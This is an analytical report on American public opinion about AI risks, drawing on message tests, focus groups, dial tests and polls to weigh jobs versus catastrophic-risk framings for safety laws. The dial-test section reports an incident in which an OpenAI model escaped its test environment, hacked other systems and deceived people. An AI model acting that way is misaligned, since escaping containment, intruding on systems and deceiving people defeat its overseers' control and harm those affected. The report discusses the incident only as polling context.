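A campaigner could argue for a frontier safety law like California's without mentioning extinction, because that law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction. Messages about these weapons worked best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, who might be harder to reach with other arguments for regulation.

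Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. Mental health would have averaged about zero without one message that did very badly, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Better-written messages might also have improved the result for existential risk, but it ranked low in nearly every group, so a complete reversal is unlikely.

### From fear for jobs to political action

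Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. People who see it this way may be very worried about AI and still ask nothing of their representatives.

This seems to conflict with the message test, where jobs ranked first. One possible explanation is that people become political about other people's jobs more readily than about their own. People aged 65 and over, especially those with adult children, responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, though presumably few of them feared losing their own jobs. In the speech experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the same age group also became more willing to sign a petition to protect workers.

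Another possibility is that choosing a message in a survey is a poor predictor of acting on it. Respondents in the message test didn't have to sign anything or contact anyone. In the speech experiment, 43% said they would sign a petition and about 3% did.

Trippenbach and colleagues go further than saying that jobs are a good subject for campaigns. They argue that mobilizing people over everyday harms will make AI more salient and so create "policy demand" for measures against AI's risks, including catastrophic ones. For this to work, several things have to be true:

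- Messages about jobs must lead people to act, not just to choose those messages in a survey.
- The action must make AI more salient, rather than only employment.
- People must then ask for rules on frontier models, and not settle for retraining or a tax on automation.

The message test provides some evidence for the first step and none for the other two. It didn't measure support for testing, licensing, a pause or any other rule. A successful campaign about jobs might well produce thousands of letters to Congress about unemployment pay rather than safety rules. To test whether fear of job loss leads to support for safety rules, researchers could show people a message about either jobs or loss of control, then let them choose between sending their representative a letter about retraining and one about safety tests.

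Historical examples make the argument more plausible but don't settle it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite campaigns on civil rights, climate and gun rights that put those issues on the political agenda. But people in those campaigns mostly mobilized over the thing they wanted changed. Using fear of job loss to win rules against bioweapons would require people to mobilize over one problem and accept a solution to another.

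### The Engagious dial tests

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tried a sequence that moved from everyday concerns to catastrophe. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so that researchers can see which sentences they like. Engagious ran two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script in four steps:

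1. Current problems, including jobs, data centers, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people.
3. Future dangers, such as people causing catastrophic harm with AI, or AI threatening people by itself.
4. Government measures, including federal safety tests, incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

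This script worked with men and women of both ideologies, but the difference between the two rounds suggests that the story of the hack did more than job worry to make people care about catastrophe. Both rounds started from people's current concerns. In the first, Engagious then cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In the second, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the hack, which most participants hadn't heard about, and catastrophe then seemed plausible to conservatives too.

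Starting with jobs therefore wasn't enough. Engagious never tested the hack without the opening about current problems, so the opening may not have been necessary. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing.

In the first round, participants supported the six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures included testing, incident reporting and export controls on AI chips, and none was meant to protect jobs. Participants who worried little about catastrophic risks may have supported them because they were uneasy about AI in general. But participants weren't asked to choose between these rules and help for workers.

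These were focus groups, not a random sample of the public, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. Its account of which messages worked is useful for choosing what to test next, but it can't show how many Americans would react the same way. Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side, which participants found weak. A well-funded opponent would probably write a better one, perhaps replacing promises about curing disease with warnings about China.

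### Catastrophic-risk worry in autumn 2026

Seismic ran its test before any AI system had done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. A year later, several polls found widespread fear of catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. About two thirds of more than 2,000 adults told Politico they saw at least a moderate chance of advanced AI destroying humanity, and 17% were almost certain of it, Landymore reports. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

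These numbers are weaker evidence of rising fear than they seem. Trippenbach and colleagues noted in 2025 that around 60% of people in various polls were already concerned about losing control of AI. The 27% figure from early summer 2026 counts voters who thought extinction was likely, which is a stricter test than thinking the chance was at least moderate. The priority people gave to AI did clearly rise.

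The Reuters/Ipsos poll also helps show whether the two worries belong to different people. Since 84% saw AI as a threat to workers and 62% worried about loss of control, at least 46% of voters must have held both views. So at least 74% of those who feared losing control of AI also saw it as a threat to workers. The reverse is less certain, because at least 22% of voters saw a threat to workers but didn't worry about losing control.

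By October, safety had also overtaken the economy as a reason for concern about AI. When Navigator Research asked people to choose their top two concerns, 44% chose safety and security, compared with 35% for the economy and 35% for effects on society. This seems to reverse Seismic's ranking, but Navigator put scams and cyberattacks in the same category as dangerous weapons and a threat to humanity, so someone worried only about voice-cloning scams would have chosen it too. People can also be more concerned about one danger but find another a better reason to sign a petition.

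If incidents like the Hugging Face hack keep happening, campaigners may not need to rely on fear of job loss to build support for safety rules. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, points out that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. That fits Seismic's finding that weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk.

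### Whether agreement would survive a party fight

Democrats and Republicans differ little on mandatory testing, but neither party's leaders have yet made opposing it a matter of party loyalty. A national campaign for frontier safety rules could give both parties a reason to take sides.

*Trump and AI* (2026) shows how unsettled Republican opinion is. In its poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Only 28% of Republicans thought Trump did the same, so at least 45% wanted safety first without believing that he did. Yet only 18% of Republicans disapproved of his AI policy, and 42% weren't sure what they thought of it.

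Republicans may have formed their own opinion about safety and be willing to keep it whatever Trump does. Or they may not have noticed a conflict with Trump because AI isn't important enough to them, and would side with him if he forced them to choose. The exit polls slightly support the second explanation, since Republicans who opposed data centers still mostly voted for Republicans.

The parties already differ more on how serious the danger is and what to do about it than on whether it exists:

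| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | Politico, in Landymore |
| AI development should pause | 58% | 44% | Politico, in Landymore |
| Stricter government regulation of AI | 80% | 61% | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒 |
| Limits on building data centers | 69% | 43% | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒 |

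In another September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). This gap in intensity matters for how much priority people give the issue. A Republican who thinks the risks are only somewhat serious can agree with a safety rule in a poll and easily drop her support when her party objects.

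The data-center results suggest that how voters encounter an issue also affects how partisan it becomes. In the areas that restricted data centers, Persily saw little difference in how Democrats and Republicans voted, but the Reuters/Ipsos poll found a 26-point gap between the parties nationally. A local measure usually concerns one kind of building and has no party label, while a bill in Congress has sponsors whom people already like or dislike.

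Neither party has yet clearly won voters' trust on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, Labow reports, though Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from the same month, gives Democrats a significant advantage. If Democrats start winning elections by campaigning on AI, Republican leaders will have more reason to attack their proposals. For now, leaders aren't split cleanly by party. Two of the three senators negotiating the bill to block unsafe models are Republicans, and both Bernie Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon have called for federal action.

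A partisan fight over AI regulation could prevent a law even if most Americans still supported stricter rules. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation, which averages to about 70% if the parties are equally large. If a fight raised Democratic support to 90% and cut Republican support to 40%, the average would still be 65%. But most Republican voters would no longer support stricter regulation, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance.

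Such an attack might begin with the doubts of conservatives in the Engagious groups. They accepted specific measures but disliked "more regulation" as an idea because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some of the men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Support for rules that sound specific and modest, such as safety tests and incident reports, should therefore hold up better than support for a new agency with broad powers.

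Opponents could also use worry about jobs to argue against a pause. Halting the development of more powerful models would cancel some data-center construction and could put people out of work well before it saved anyone's job. Someone who supports a pause only because she fears unemployment would then have to decide whether she worries more about jobs lost to the pause or jobs lost to AI.
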